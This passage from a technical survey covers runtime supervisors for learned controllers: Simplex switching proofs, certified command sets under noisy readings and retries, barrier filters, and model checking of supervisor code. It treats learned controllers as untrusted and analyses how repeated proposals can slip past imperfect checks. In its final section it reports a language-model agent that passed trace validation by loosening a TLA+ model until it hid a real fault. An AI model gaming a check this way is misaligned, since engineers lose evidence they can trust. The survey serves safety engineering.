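In a similar test with pedestrians, the car occasionally reached states in which the shield had no safe action. A correct shield prevents such states as long as the plant follows the model, so the simulated car must have departed from the model. Cano Córdoba and colleagues attribute this to the coarse grid on which they represented positions and speeds. They had overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking to allow for the grid. The car never broke the safety rule, but the proof did not apply at those moments.

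### Proving the switching architecture

The RSS formula shows that braking works if it starts in time. A safety proof for the whole car must also cover control switching between the learned controller and the fallback controller. Eberhart and colleagues developed a program logic for such proofs, a set of rules for deriving statements about a program from statements about its parts.

Their logic extends the one that Tony Hoare published in 1969, in which [P] α [Q] means that if P is true when program α starts, Q is true when it ends. They add two conditions and write the resulting "Hoare quintuple" as

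A : [P] α [Q] : G

If P is true at the start, then G stays true for as long as the assumption A does. If A holds throughout, the program α also terminates with Q true. For emergency braking, α is the braking program, P means the gap to the car ahead is greater than d, G means there is no collision, A limits how hard the car ahead brakes, and Q means the braking car has stopped. The assume-guarantee contract from the previous section has the same form.

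The quintuple A : [true] α [true] : true specifies a learned controller α whose behaviour is unknown. It requires only that α terminates, and a variant of the logic drops even that requirement. The switching logic runs α only while a condition C holds, then starts the fallback controller. To prove the combination safe, an engineer shows that the guarantee G holds up to the moment C first fails, and that the fallback controller's starting condition P is true at that moment.

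When the fallback controller takes over, C is already false, and P may be false too. If both require a gap greater than d, both fail when the gap reaches exactly d, since distances do not jump. One remedy is to add a margin ε to the switching condition, so that the fallback controller takes over at d + ε, while P still holds. Control returns to the learned controller only at a larger margin, ε′. To rule out endless switching, Eberhart and colleagues add a counter or a timer, which eventually leaves the fallback controller in charge until its program ends.

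The rules also work for several layers of fallback. In the main example, a car on a three-lane road must pull over and stop at a given point on the shoulder. The preferred fallback controller reaches that point without a collision if the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them brakes or accelerates, a simpler one takes over, which only keeps the RSS distance to the cars ahead. The proof reuses the separate proofs for the two controllers to show that the car reaches its stopping point safely if the other cars keep a constant speed, and otherwise still avoids a collision as long as nobody drives into it from behind.

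The proof's only restriction on the unknown controller is that it must not skip lanes. This limits what the controller's commands can do to the car, not how it chooses them, so an engineer could enforce it at the interface.

Eberhart and colleagues then ran simulations in which a research planner from Mazda served as the unknown controller. No run ended in a collision, and the automated car reached its stopping point whenever the other cars did not brake. In one run, a car in the next lane braked while the automated car was accelerating to merge. The simpler fallback controller slowed the automated car, then returned control to the preferred fallback controller, which completed the merge. When the other car braked for longer, the preferred controller switched to a different plan and merged further back.

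### Black-Box Simplex

The architectures described so far need a verified fallback controller. Verifying one is manageable for a car that only has to brake, but much harder for a group of aircraft converging on the same point. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The fallback controller can also be a neural network, because the switching logic checks each plan before relying on it.

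The switching logic always stores one plan, which is a sequence of commands that it has already checked. Each cycle has five steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller produces a plan that begins with this command and continues with its own.
3. The switching logic checks the new plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored plan stays.
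4. The switching logic sends the first command of the stored plan to the plant and removes it from the plan. If only one command is left, it keeps that command and repeats it in later cycles.
5. The plant moves to its next state.

A plan is permanently safe if, under every disturbance the model allows, the plant stays within its limits while it carries out the plan and then repeats the last command forever. For the motorway car, such a plan could be to accelerate at the proposed rate for a tenth of a second, brake at 6 m/s² until the car stops, and then stay stopped.

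The safety theorem states that if the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the switching logic accepts only such plans, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers output. The proof is again by induction. At every step, the stored plan is either a new one that has passed the check or the remainder of the old one, and the remainder of a permanently safe plan is itself permanently safe.

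Mehmood and colleagues also prove a transparency theorem. The learned controller's command always reaches the plant if three conditions hold: every command it proposes leaves some way to keep the plant safe, the fallback controller finds a permanently safe plan whenever one exists, and the switching logic accepts every such plan. These conditions are much harder to meet than those of the safety theorem, and the first applies to the learned controller itself.

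In their test with aircraft, simulated F-16s start evenly spaced on a circle and fly towards the opposite side, so they would all meet in the middle. The fallback controller consists of neural networks that compress ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu was designed for two aircraft, and with three, the networks fail without the plan check, letting two aircraft come within 175 ft of each other. With the check and a required separation of 1,500 ft, the closest distance is 1,602 ft. With four aircraft, both versions are safe, but the closest distance is 5,342 ft with the networks alone and 1,600 ft with the check, which lets the aircraft fly much closer to their intended routes.

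With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone are unsafe again, while the checked version keeps a minimum separation of 1,500.5 ft. That is half a foot above the 1,500 ft limit, a distance an aircraft covers in less than a thousandth of a second at 807 ft/s. The small margin shows that the supervisor intervenes no more than it has to, but a tiny error in the flight model could push the separation below the limit. The separation would still be well above 500 ft, the distance that counts as a near collision.

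Mehmood and colleagues also simulated twelve robots crossing a circle. The switching logic rejected ten plans and used the stored plan each time. All twelve robots reached their targets without a collision. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, and the minimum allowed was 1.7.

The switching logic has to finish its check before the next command is due. If it runs out of time, it continues with the stored plan, so a slow check reduces performance but not safety. The simulation of a single aircraft runs 55 times faster than real time. If one processor simulated all fifteen aircraft in turn, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. An aircraft needs nearly two minutes to cross the circle, so using this method in flight would probably require faster code or more processors.

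### When the plant departs from its model

All of these proofs assume that the plant behaves as the model allows. In the RSS example with a response time of 0.5 s, if a wet road reduces the rear car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the required gap rises from 100 to 142 m. A supervisor that still uses the old figure can then let the car get 41 m too close. Similarly, the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues guarantee nothing once the environment does something the model excludes, because their algorithm counts the game as won from that point.

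*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks a running system against a model that engineers have already proved safe. It derives a runtime monitor from the verified model, and the monitor compares successive measurements to test whether the model permits the change between them. As long as the test succeeds, the safety proof applies to the current run. If it fails, the system switches to a fallback action, which is certain to be safe only if the deviation from the model is within known bounds.

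In the motorway car, full braking at 6 m/s² should reduce the speed by 0.6 m/s per cycle. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the reduction is 0.4 m/s, a shortfall of 0.2 m/s per cycle. Under the contract, each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.5 m/s, so two readings can differ by 1 m/s through error alone. The monitor therefore needs about half a second of braking to detect reliably that the car is braking too weakly. The designer still needs a cautious value for b_min, or a way to estimate the grip before an emergency.

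In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extend this approach to the program that runs on the vehicle. They used three theorem provers to connect the verified model to an executable controller, which they tested on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the model describes the physical environment faithfully, and verified monitors check this during the run.

### Timing, bypasses and the measured state

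The proof also assumes that the supervisor produces a command in every cycle, even when the learned controller crashes or enters an infinite loop, because the induction moves from one cycle to the next. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit, after which the switching logic uses a default plan. They also suggest running the two unverified controllers on separate hardware, so that neither can crash an operating system that the switching logic depends on.

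The proofs also need the no-bypass condition, which is stricter under the arbitrary-output model. A network with write access to the brake controller violates the condition even if it has never used that access, because the proof has to cover the case where it does.

Finally, the basic versions of these proofs assume that the plant's state, here the gap and the speeds, is known exactly, whereas a real supervisor has only measurements. The supervisor can allow for small, bounded errors by requiring a larger gap, but the proof needs a different argument when the state has to be estimated from incomplete or noisy data.

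## Guarantees when the state is estimated and rejected commands are retried

The contract for the motorway car allows errors of up to 0.5 m/s in each speed reading and 1 m in the gap reading. Suppose the radar reports 30 m/s for the car, 25 m/s for the car ahead and a gap of 32 m. The true values could be 30.5 m/s, 24.5 m/s and 31 m. The proof for exact states still holds if the supervisor accepts a command only when it would be safe in every state within these error bounds. If delays are ignored, a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² then requires a measured gap of at least 32.6 m, compared with 27 m for exact readings, so the supervisor would reject it at the measured gap of 32 m.

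This works as long as the errors are bounded. For many sensors, engineers know only that small errors are common and large ones rare. Any check on such readings will sometimes accept an unsafe command, and the proof has to account for how often this happens. That depends on how many commands the learned controller may propose. A planner that samples many candidate paths, or a language model that plans a robot's actions, typically keeps proposing alternatives until one passes.

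*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses noisy readings and retries together. It is a draft preprint (version 0.5) and reports no experiments, so its value is in its theorems. The proofs are short enough to follow here.

### Ten tries at a 5% error rate

For example, a robot might need to leave a room through one of ten corridors, all of which are blocked. Each corridor has its own noisy sensor. The supervisor accepts a corridor if its sensor reading falls below a threshold, which engineers set so that a blocked corridor passes 5% of the time. The learned controller proposes the corridors one after another, and the robot takes the first one the supervisor accepts.

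This is a concrete version of Wan and colleagues' example. The supervisor rejects all ten corridors with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, so it accepts a blocked one with probability 0.40. With 50 corridors, that probability rises to 0.92. The controller doesn't have to be hostile or know anything about the sensors. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to software that selects among new versions of an AI agent. If the software has three independent chances to accept a bad version, each with probability 1/4, it accepts one with probability 37/64, or 58%.

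These figures assume that the tests err independently. If the tests always err together, the probability of at least one error stays at 5% however often the controller tries. If no two tests ever err together, the probabilities add up, reaching 50% after ten tries and 100% after twenty. An engineer who doesn't know how the errors are related can guarantee only that the probability is no higher than this sum.

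In the motorway car, the supervisor checks every proposal within one cycle against the same radar reading. If that reading overstates the gap, the same error affects the checks of +2, +1.5 and +1 m/s², so retrying adds little risk. If the network instead retries in the next cycle and the new reading has fresh noise, the tries are close to independent, and ten of them take one second.

If the supervisor allows at most ten tries, lowering the error rate to 0.5% per try would keep the total risk at or below 5%, even if errors on different tries are dependent. Repeating a noisy check and taking a majority vote is less reliable, because votes that use the same bad reading can all be wrong together. A formula in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* requires 125 votes per candidate to keep the total risk for ten candidates below 1% when a check wrongly accepts at most a third of the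 time, but it assumes fresh, independent randomness in each vote. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which analyses imperfect checks on AI-generated answers, points out that repeated checks of the same candidate are not independent.

### Certifying a set of commands

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose computing the whole set of acceptable commands before looking at any proposed command. The supervisor starts with the region of states consistent with the readings. It then includes a command only if it is safe in every state in that region, meaning that the fallback controller could still take over afterwards. For the radar readings above, the certified set is every acceleration from −6 to about +0.87 m/s².

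The requirement now applies to the set of commands the supervisor would accept, which must, with high probability, contain no unsafe command. The network can propose a thousand accelerations in one cycle, and the supervisor compares each with the same interval. If that interval contains no unsafe acceleration, the supervisor rejects every unsafe proposal.

The corridor check also defines the set of corridors with readings below the threshold. If ten corridors are blocked, this set contains at least one of them with probability 0.40. The 5% figure was correct for a single corridor chosen in advance, but the robot takes whichever corridor passes.

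### The separation theorem

Wan and colleagues prove that, for a single step, the probability that the worst possible controller gets an unsafe proposal executed exactly equals the probability that the certified set contains an unsafe command. This controller has access to the true state, the sensor noise and the certified set.

The plant executes a proposal only if it is in the set, so it can execute an unsafe one only if the set contains an unsafe command. Conversely, if the set contains an unsafe command, the worst controller can find and propose it. Reliable sets are therefore necessary and sufficient for a limit on unsafe proposals that holds for every controller.

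For a whole run, reliable sets, a verified fallback controller and the no-bypass condition together are enough to limit the probability that the system violates its safety requirement. A run can be safe without reliable sets, because an "unsafe" command here is one without a safety proof. For example, accelerating at +2 m/s² when the gap is too short causes no collision if the car ahead never brakes.

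Over T steps, the probability of a violation is at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where α_t limits the probability that the set at step t contains an unsafe command, and η limits the probability that the safety argument made at design time fails. The sum grows fast. The car makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so even a risk of one in a million per step adds up to 3.6% per hour. At 5% per step, the bound reaches 100% after two seconds and says nothing more.

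An estimator with a guarantee for the whole run gives a better bound. It produces a region at every step, and the probability that the true state is ever outside that step's region is at most Γ. The bound is then Γ + ε₁ + … + ε_T + η.

| Term | Event whose probability it limits | Example in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Γ | The true state is outside the region at some step | The radar overstates the gap by more than the region allows |
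| ε_t | The set at step t includes a command that is unsafe somewhere in the region | The supervisor tests commands on randomly sampled scenarios and misses a collision |
| η | The design-time safety argument fails | The brakes are weaker than the model assumes |

If the supervisor computes the set with a fixed, correct formula instead of random sampling, every ε_t is zero and the bound shrinks to Γ + η. Wan and colleagues recommend this design, which leaves the state estimate as the only statistical part of the loop. If the readings are also exact, Γ is zero and the result is the classical Simplex guarantee.

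The region has to cover all the measured quantities at once. Three independent 95% intervals, one each for the gap and the two speeds, contain all three true values only 86% of the time, and with 13 quantities this falls to 51%.

### What to recheck after retraining

None of the three terms refers to a particular learned controller, because each already covers the worst one. Engineers can therefore retrain the network, or replace it in the middle of a run, without changing the bound. This holds under three conditions:

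- **No bypass.** The plant executes either a member of the certified set or the fallback controller's command.
- **A design-time certificate.** Engineers have shown in advance that the system meets its requirement if it executes only safe proposals and otherwise switches to the fallback controller. The figure for η must hold for every learned controller.
- **A certified set that does not depend on what the learned controller supplies.** The supervisor may use the controller's suggestions to narrow the set, since removing commands cannot make it unsafe. It must not skip the check when the network reports high confidence, because a network that always did so would never be checked.

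The estimator's guarantee must also hold for every controller, and retraining can break this condition even if the supervisor doesn't change. Suppose engineers measured the radar's errors while the old network kept gaps of 60 m. If the new network follows at 35 m, the errors may differ, so those measurements no longer support the old value of Γ. Error limits derived from the sensor's physics don't have this problem.

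*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) gives a guarantee tied to one controller. A simulated car meets a person who may be walking or riding a Segway, and the car's safety filter estimates which. In 20,000 simulated encounters of up to 10 seconds, 438 were unsafe. From these results, Hu certified a safety level of 97.34%, with a one in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong. After excluding starting situations in which the estimate was likely to fail, Hu counted 107 unsafe runs and certified 99.21%. Both figures apply to encounters between one driving policy and one simulated opponent. The policy is an input to the procedure, so engineers would have to repeat the runs after retraining it. Wan and colleagues cite this method as one that does not, by itself, cover every controller.

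After retraining, then, engineers need to recheck four things:

- whether the interface has changed, including output ranges and access rights
- whether any error figure came from runs with the old network
- whether the supervisor uses anything that the network computes
- how often the supervisor now rejects proposals

The supervisor may depend on the network in ways that are less visible than a confidence score. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that plan with learned predictions, warns that a shared map or internal state, like a shared sensor, can make the supervisor and the network fail together. The last check is for performance, which the theorem does not cover. A bad network cannot raise the bound, but it can leave the fallback controller driving most of the way.

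If the interface and the error limits still hold, the fallback controller, the formula for the certified set and the safety argument behind them need no new analysis. The theorem covers only one supervisor on the path to the plant. A car with separate supervisors for steering and braking would need a new risk calculation, because each supervisor would have to account for decisions it might not observe.

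### When the readings cannot settle the question

A supervisor could make its sets perfectly reliable by leaving them empty. The impossibility theorem in the same preprint limits how far it can do better. It concerns two possible states and a command that is safe in one but unsafe in the other. Three quantities matter:

- Risk is the probability that the set contains an unsafe command when the plant is in the state where the command is unsafe.
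- Lost usefulness is the probability that the set leaves the command out when it is safe.
- Distinguishability measures how differently the readings behave in the two states. It is the largest difference in probability that any event based on the readings can have, from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for readings that never overlap.

Wan and colleagues prove that

risk + lost usefulness + distinguishability ≥ 1

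Suppose distinguishability is 0.1 and the permitted risk is 0.01. In the unsafe state, the set may contain the command at most 1% of the time. In the safe state, this probability can differ by at most 10 percentage points, so the supervisor accepts the command at most 11% of the time.

In the exact-state example, accelerating at +2 m/s² was safe at a gap of 27.05 m but not at 26.8 m. If the speeds are known and the radar's gap error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m, a single reading gives a distinguishability of about 0.1 between these gaps. Averaging 16 independent readings of an unchanging gap would raise it to 0.38 and the limit on usefulness to 39%. Averaging would not remove an unknown constant offset in the radar.

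*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion paper, shows that extra readings can distinguish two particular states as reliably as desired without ever being enough to certify a command. This happens when the command's safety depends partly on something the sensors do not measure. For example, a radar that measures only the difference between the two cars' speeds leaves their braking distances unknown, however precise it is.

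A system can still operate safely when its readings are ambiguous. Engineers may be able to prove in advance that the plant never reaches the unsafe state. Otherwise, the supervisor can restrict the controller to commands that are safe in both states, such as gentler acceleration, or switch to the fallback controller if no such command exists. Better readings shrink the region of possible states and enlarge the certified set. In this design, poor sensors therefore reduce performance but not safety, as long as the region fully accounts for their errors.

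Deliberate interference makes the problem harder because its errors follow no known distribution. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies supervisors for learned controllers in mobile phone networks, where many measurements come from customers' handsets. Without ordinary noise, a supervisor that intervenes only when necessary can withstand q corrupted channels if and only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be determined after any 2q channels are removed. For instance, three direct measurements of a gap are enough to withstand one corrupted sensor because the two correct ones will agree, but with only two measurements, the supervisor cannot tell which is false.

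If the condition fails, Al-Eryani constructs a safe and an unsafe run with identical readings, which corresponds to zero distinguishability. No detector can tell them apart, however much data or computing power it has. In the network that Al-Eryani analyses, trusted measurements from three counters beyond the attacker's reach raised the number of tolerable corrupted channels from two to six.

### Safety filters that allow for measurement error

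Control engineers worked on noisy readings before anyone analysed retries. Many of their filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In the car, h could be the gap minus the required gap. The filter limits how fast h may fall, with a stricter limit as h approaches zero, and picks the permitted command closest to the proposal. The permitted commands form a set, so with an exact state and a correct model these filters already withstand retries.

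*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adapts the condition to estimated states. It subtracts a penalty, e × (C₁ + C₂‖u‖), from the estimated rate of change of h, where e is the largest possible estimation error, ‖u‖ is the size of the command, and C₁ and C₂ reflect how strongly the condition depends on the state. The penalty grows with the size of the command because an error in the state can change the effect of a larger command more. The method assumes that engineers know e and that a measurement determines the state uniquely, without random noise.

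The tightened condition may leave no permitted command. Dean and colleagues note that designers often respond by penalising violations of the condition instead of forbidding them, which keeps the filter running but gives up the strict guarantee. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combines the method with a fallback controller and tests it on a Segway that estimates its state from a stereo camera.

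van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, prove that a permitted command always exists, even with limited actuators. Their filter predicts where the fallback controller would take the plant from the estimated state, surrounds that path with a margin for error, and requires the whole band to stay safe and end in a region that the fallback controller can hold. They assume bounded noise, an estimator with a known error limit, and a fallback controller that tolerates estimation errors. They also assume that the plant model is exact, which excludes wind or a wet road. Their most general formula for the margin grows exponentially with the length of the prediction, so it may be impractical for some systems.

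*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) instead guarantees that the plant stays in the original safe set when estimation errors are small, and in a somewhat larger set when they are larger. For plants with finitely many states, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) tracks the set of states the plant could be in, which is the discrete form of the certified set, and lets the learner choose only actions that are safe for that whole set.

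One experiment complicates the case for filtering commands. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated delivery drones whose satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 60 m. A trained policy slowed each drone, held its speed or accelerated it, and a near miss meant passing within 100 m of another drone. They tested two filters, which both first computed the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings. One then used a barrier condition to override the policy's commands, which had a negligible effect on safety. The other gave the policy that situation as input and executed its command unchanged, which reduced near misses by 90%.

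The command filter in this study lacked the verified fallback controller that the separation theorem requires, so when none of the three actions met the condition, it took the least bad one. Its results also depended heavily on how the barrier function weighted closing speed. The input filter did better because the policy had learned to keep drones apart, so engineers would have to measure its benefit again after retraining the policy.

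## Model checking the supervisory software and matching the model to the code

The proofs so far treat the supervisor as a rule for accepting or replacing each proposal. The deployed supervisor is a program that stores, from one cycle to the next, which controller is in charge, how many messages have arrived late and how long ago it last switched. A mistake in tracking this information can make the supervisor fail even if its rule is correct. Uber's one-second suppression of braking came from a timer of this kind. Model checking can find such mistakes.

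### Building the model and running the checker

Most of what a supervisor stores is modes, counters, latches and timers. A mode records which controller has command. A counter records how often something has happened, such as a late message. A latch is a flag that, once on, stays on until someone resets it. A timer measures how long a condition has lasted. In a program that runs once per cycle, a timer is a counter of cycles, so 0.3 seconds in the motorway car is three cycles. The engineer gives each of these a variable with a small range and writes down how one cycle changes it.

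The gap and the speeds take infinitely many values, so the model has to represent them more simply. One option is a single true-or-false variable, "recoverable", with the braking-distance formula proved separately.

The arbitrary-output model replaces the network. The supervisor's checks sort proposals into a few classes, such as acceptable, rejected, missing and not-a-number, so the model can be simplified to output any one of these classes in each cycle. These four classes can represent every possible output, provided that the code treats all members of a class the same way.

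Engineers write the requirements as temporal-logic formulas or as invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. To check the invariants, the model checker starts from the initial state and computes every state reachable in one cycle, then in two, and so on, testing each new state. It records the states it has visited, so in a finite model it eventually finds no new ones. If it has found no violation by then, the invariants hold for every sequence of network outputs, however long.

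The steps that the model checker prints after a violation are called a counterexample. A breadth-first search, which proceeds cycle by cycle, returns the shortest one. For a progress property, the counterexample is instead a finite run followed by a loop that can repeat forever.

The main limit on model checking is the number of states. Twenty true-or-false variables have about a million combinations, and thirty have about a billion. Engineers therefore leave out of the model everything that the requirements don't depend on.

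### An illustration: counting bad commands

The following supervisor is invented, but the mistake in it is easy to make. A command is "bad" if it jumps too far from the previous one. A single jump is harmless, but several close together suggest a fault. The supervisor passes every command through, including bad ones, until it receives a third consecutive bad command. It then trips, which means it replaces that command with the fallback controller's and leaves the fallback controller in charge until a technician resets the supervisor.

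One cycle of the model has four steps:

1. The arbitrary component chooses "good" or "bad".
2. If the latch is on, the supervisor sends the fallback controller's command, and the cycle ends.
3. Otherwise, a bad command adds 1 to the counter and a good one sets it to 0.
4. If the counter has reached 3, the latch turns on and the fallback controller's command goes out. If not, the proposal goes out.

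The model has four states: a count of 0, 1 or 2, and tripped. Suppose the engineer first requires the supervisor to trip eventually if bad commands keep recurring, which in temporal logic is G F bad → F tripped. The checker returns a counterexample in which the sequence bad, bad, good repeats forever. The counter never gets past 2, although two thirds of the commands that reach the plant are bad.

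An obvious repair is to subtract 1 from the counter after a good command, with a minimum of 0, instead of resetting it. On the same pattern the counter now goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and the supervisor trips at step 5. But the checker finds another loop, in which bad and good commands alternate and the counter moves between 1 and 0.

No sensible counter would satisfy this requirement, because the supervisor would have to trip even if the network produced only one bad command an hour. The engineer has to decide how many bad commands are tolerable. A usable version would allow at most two bad commands in any six consecutive commands sent to the plant. A supervisor that trips on the third bad command in the last six meets this requirement.

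| Supervisor trips when | On bad, bad, good | On bad, good | Largest share of bad commands that can go on forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bad in a row | Never | Never | 2/3 |
| Counter (+1 bad, −1 good) reaches 3 | Step 5 | Never | 1/2 |
| 3 bad in the last 6 | Step 4 | Step 5 | 1/3 |

The new requirement is a safety property, so its counterexamples are finite, and here they are short. If the commands arrive in the order bad, bad, good, bad, either of the first two rules lets three bad commands through in four cycles.

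The stricter rule also causes more false trips, which the checker does not measure because it ignores how likely each sequence is. If 1% of commands are bad at random, then at ten commands a second, three bad commands in a row occur about every 28 hours, while three in any six occur about every three hours. The engineer would have to weigh these false trips separately.

### Choosing a tool

SPIN, NuSMV, UPPAAL and TLA+ are among the best-known tools for this work. They differ mainly in what they make easy to describe.

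| Tool | Most natural description | Use in a supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Processes that run at their own pace and exchange messages | Checks spread over several computers, where messages arrive late or out of order |
| NuSMV | Variables that all change together once per cycle | A single control loop with many flags, since formulas can stand for large sets of states at once |
| UPPAAL | Clocks that measure continuous time | Deadlines and time-outs that do not line up with cycles |
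| TLA+, with its checker TLC | State machines written in set theory, at any level of detail | Queues, logs and other data structures, and comparison with recorded runs |

The motorway car's supervisor runs in a single loop at ten cycles a second, so NuSMV would be a natural start. SPIN would become more attractive if the fallback controller ran on its own computer and the two had to agree on which controller was in charge.

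In *Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2019) compared three methods, using a slightly different set of tools, on a module from Zenuity, a Swedish developer of automated driving software. The module manages the modes of a lane change. In each cycle, a planner sends it a request for a change to the left, a change to the right or no change. Two of their models replace the planner with the arbitrary-output model, so the request can take any of the three values in every cycle.

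The requirement was that the car changes lanes to the side it has indicated. Earlier work had shown that the code could break a similar requirement, because the car could indicate right, check the traffic on the right, and then move left. The comparison therefore tested how each method exposes a known kind of fault.

- **Supremica**, a tool for state machines that share events and variables, built a model with 1,522,117 reachable states. It checked them in less than a second and printed a counterexample of 43 events.
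- **TLA+** needed 250 lines for the same code, and TLC found a counterexample of five steps. The trace is probably shorter because one step covers a whole function, which the Supremica model splits into several events.
- **SPARK**, a subset of the programming language Ada, comes with tools that try to prove conditions written before and after each procedure. They proved most of the conditions but not the one for lane changes, and gave too little information to tell whether the code was wrong or the conditions were too weak.

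Selvaraj and colleagues attribute part of SPARK's difficulty to having written the code first and added the conditions afterwards. SPARK also catches faults such as division by zero and overflow, and modelling these would greatly complicate the other two models. The researchers conclude that no single method was enough. The study covered only one module and one requirement, so it provides little evidence of how the tools would rank elsewhere.

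For both successful models, the researchers translated the MATLAB code by hand. A mistake in translation can produce a false alarm or hide a real fault.

### Counterexamples that the real network would never produce

The loop bad, bad, good disproves the claim that the supervisor limits bad commands for every possible controller. This particular network may never produce the loop, so reporting it as an expected failure would overstate the result. But the result would still hold if the network were retrained, so it is worth keeping even if the network has never behaved that way in testing.

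The engineer has two sound options. One is to change the supervisor, which in the illustration adds a few states and causes some false trips, but the guarantee again covers every network. The other is to write down an assumption about the network that excludes the loop. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, which needs supporting evidence.

A counterexample can also be false because the model is wrong about the supervisor. Since the supervisor is ordinary code, an engineer can easily check for this by running it on the inputs from the counterexample, without the network or the car. If the code goes through the same modes as the model, the gap in the supervisor is real, and the only open question is whether the network could trigger it. If the code does something else, the first step where the two differ shows where the model needs correcting.

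### Proofs that hold because the model blocks the danger

The opposite error, proving a faulty supervisor safe, is more dangerous because the result is reassuring. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows two ways this can happen in a formal proof. In its example, a car has to stop before a stationary obstacle. A black-box controller may request any acceleration within fixed bounds, and a safety controller overrides it when necessary. Differential dynamic logic describes programs together with the differential equations of the system they control.

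Any such model needs an assumption about obstacles, because no controller can avoid one that appears directly in front of the car. The assumption here is that the car always has room to brake when the obstacle's position is announced. In the first faulty model, the environment announces a new position in every cycle. The safety controller checks only whether one more cycle of full acceleration would reach the obstacle, which is far too late to begin braking. The proof still succeeds because each new position must leave room to brake, so the obstacle keeps moving out of the way.

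With the motorway figures, a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 m to stop. If the obstacle is 75 m ahead and the car doesn't brake for a tenth of a second, it has 72 m left. The model then places the obstacle at least 75 m ahead again, so even a controller that never brakes would appear safe.

The same mistake is easy to make with the variable "recoverable". If the model allows it to be true at the start of every cycle, regardless of the supervisor's previous command, a supervisor that never uses the fallback controller will pass verification. The variable may stay true only if the previous command passed the look-ahead check or came from the fallback controller.

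The second error is an assumption so strict that it excludes every run in which the supervisor has to act. In this logic, a statement about "all runs" covers only the runs that satisfy the assumptions. If no run satisfies them, every requirement is true. Model checking can also produce such proofs, which logicians call vacuous. For example, if "fault" can never become true in the model, G (fault → F≤3 fallback) holds even if the car has no fallback controller.

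Selvaraj and colleagues prove two theorems for ruling out these errors, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Each theorem gives a condition that links the assumptions to the loop invariant, which is the property that a proof by induction shows is preserved from one cycle to the next. If a model meets the condition and is proved safe, it does not have the corresponding error.

A finite model allows simpler precautions. The engineer can ask the checker to prove that the supervisor never trips. The proof should fail, and the checker should return a run in which the supervisor trips. The engineer can also delete the line that turns the latch on and check the requirement again. If the requirement still holds, the original proof gave no evidence that the latch works.

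### Comparing recorded runs with the model

Even a carefully written model may not match the deployed code. Trace validation checks the match by recording what the code does and testing whether the model allows the same behavior. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for programs that run on several computers.

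The programmer adds logging statements where the program completes a step of the model. Each log entry can name the step and list the variables that changed. TLC then looks for a path through the model that matches the whole log. If there is none, the point where the search stops is a good place to start looking for the discrepancy, which may be in the code, the model or the logging.

Suppose the code in the illustration also resets its counter when a proposal fails to arrive, a case the engineer forgot to model. A log in which the count falls from 2 to 0 without a good command would match no path in the model. This matters because a controller that kept repeating the pattern bad, bad, missing would never trip the supervisor.

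Logs may leave out variables, and TLC then tries all values that fit. Omitting variables saves effort but weakens the test. If this supervisor's log omitted the counter, TLC could fill in whatever count made the rest of the log acceptable, and the faulty reset might go unnoticed.

Cirstea and colleagues tried the method on several programs and found discrepancies in every one, including serious bugs that conventional quality assurance had missed. They state that the method offers no formal guarantee of correctness. It checks only recorded runs, and it does not check progress properties because every log is finite.

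*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a larger application of trace validation, to Microsoft software that keeps several servers in agreement. Getting the model to accept most of the recorded traces took about two engineer-months, spread over four months. Trace validation exposed a serious safety bug in how the software marks entries as committed.

The team later applied the method to a second, simpler model with much less effort and without changing the source code. A single matching path is enough, so TLC can follow one path to its end before trying others. On this model, that reduced the time for a trace from about an hour to less than a second.

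A supervisor with one control loop should be easier to match to its model than either of these systems, because each cycle's log entry corresponds to one step of the model. Recording runs that reach the rare modes is harder.

### Models written by language-model agents

Many projects have not used model checking because writing models by hand takes so much work. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses agents, language models that can run tools, to do this work. The agents read a program's code, documentation and bug reports, propose invariants, write a TLA+ model, add logging to the code and validate the model against the resulting traces. After model checking, they try to reproduce each violation in the real program.

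Trace validation alone would be a poor guide for such agents. It rejects a model only for allowing too little, so an agent can always pass it by making the model more permissive. In one case, an agent modelling how a server receives new log entries made a trace fit by letting the new entries overwrite the end of the log unconditionally. The trace passed, but in the model a delayed message could now erase an entry that the servers had already committed. Model checking caught the error because it rejects models that allow too much, at least if the invariants are right. The correct repair overwrites existing entries only when they conflict with the new ones.

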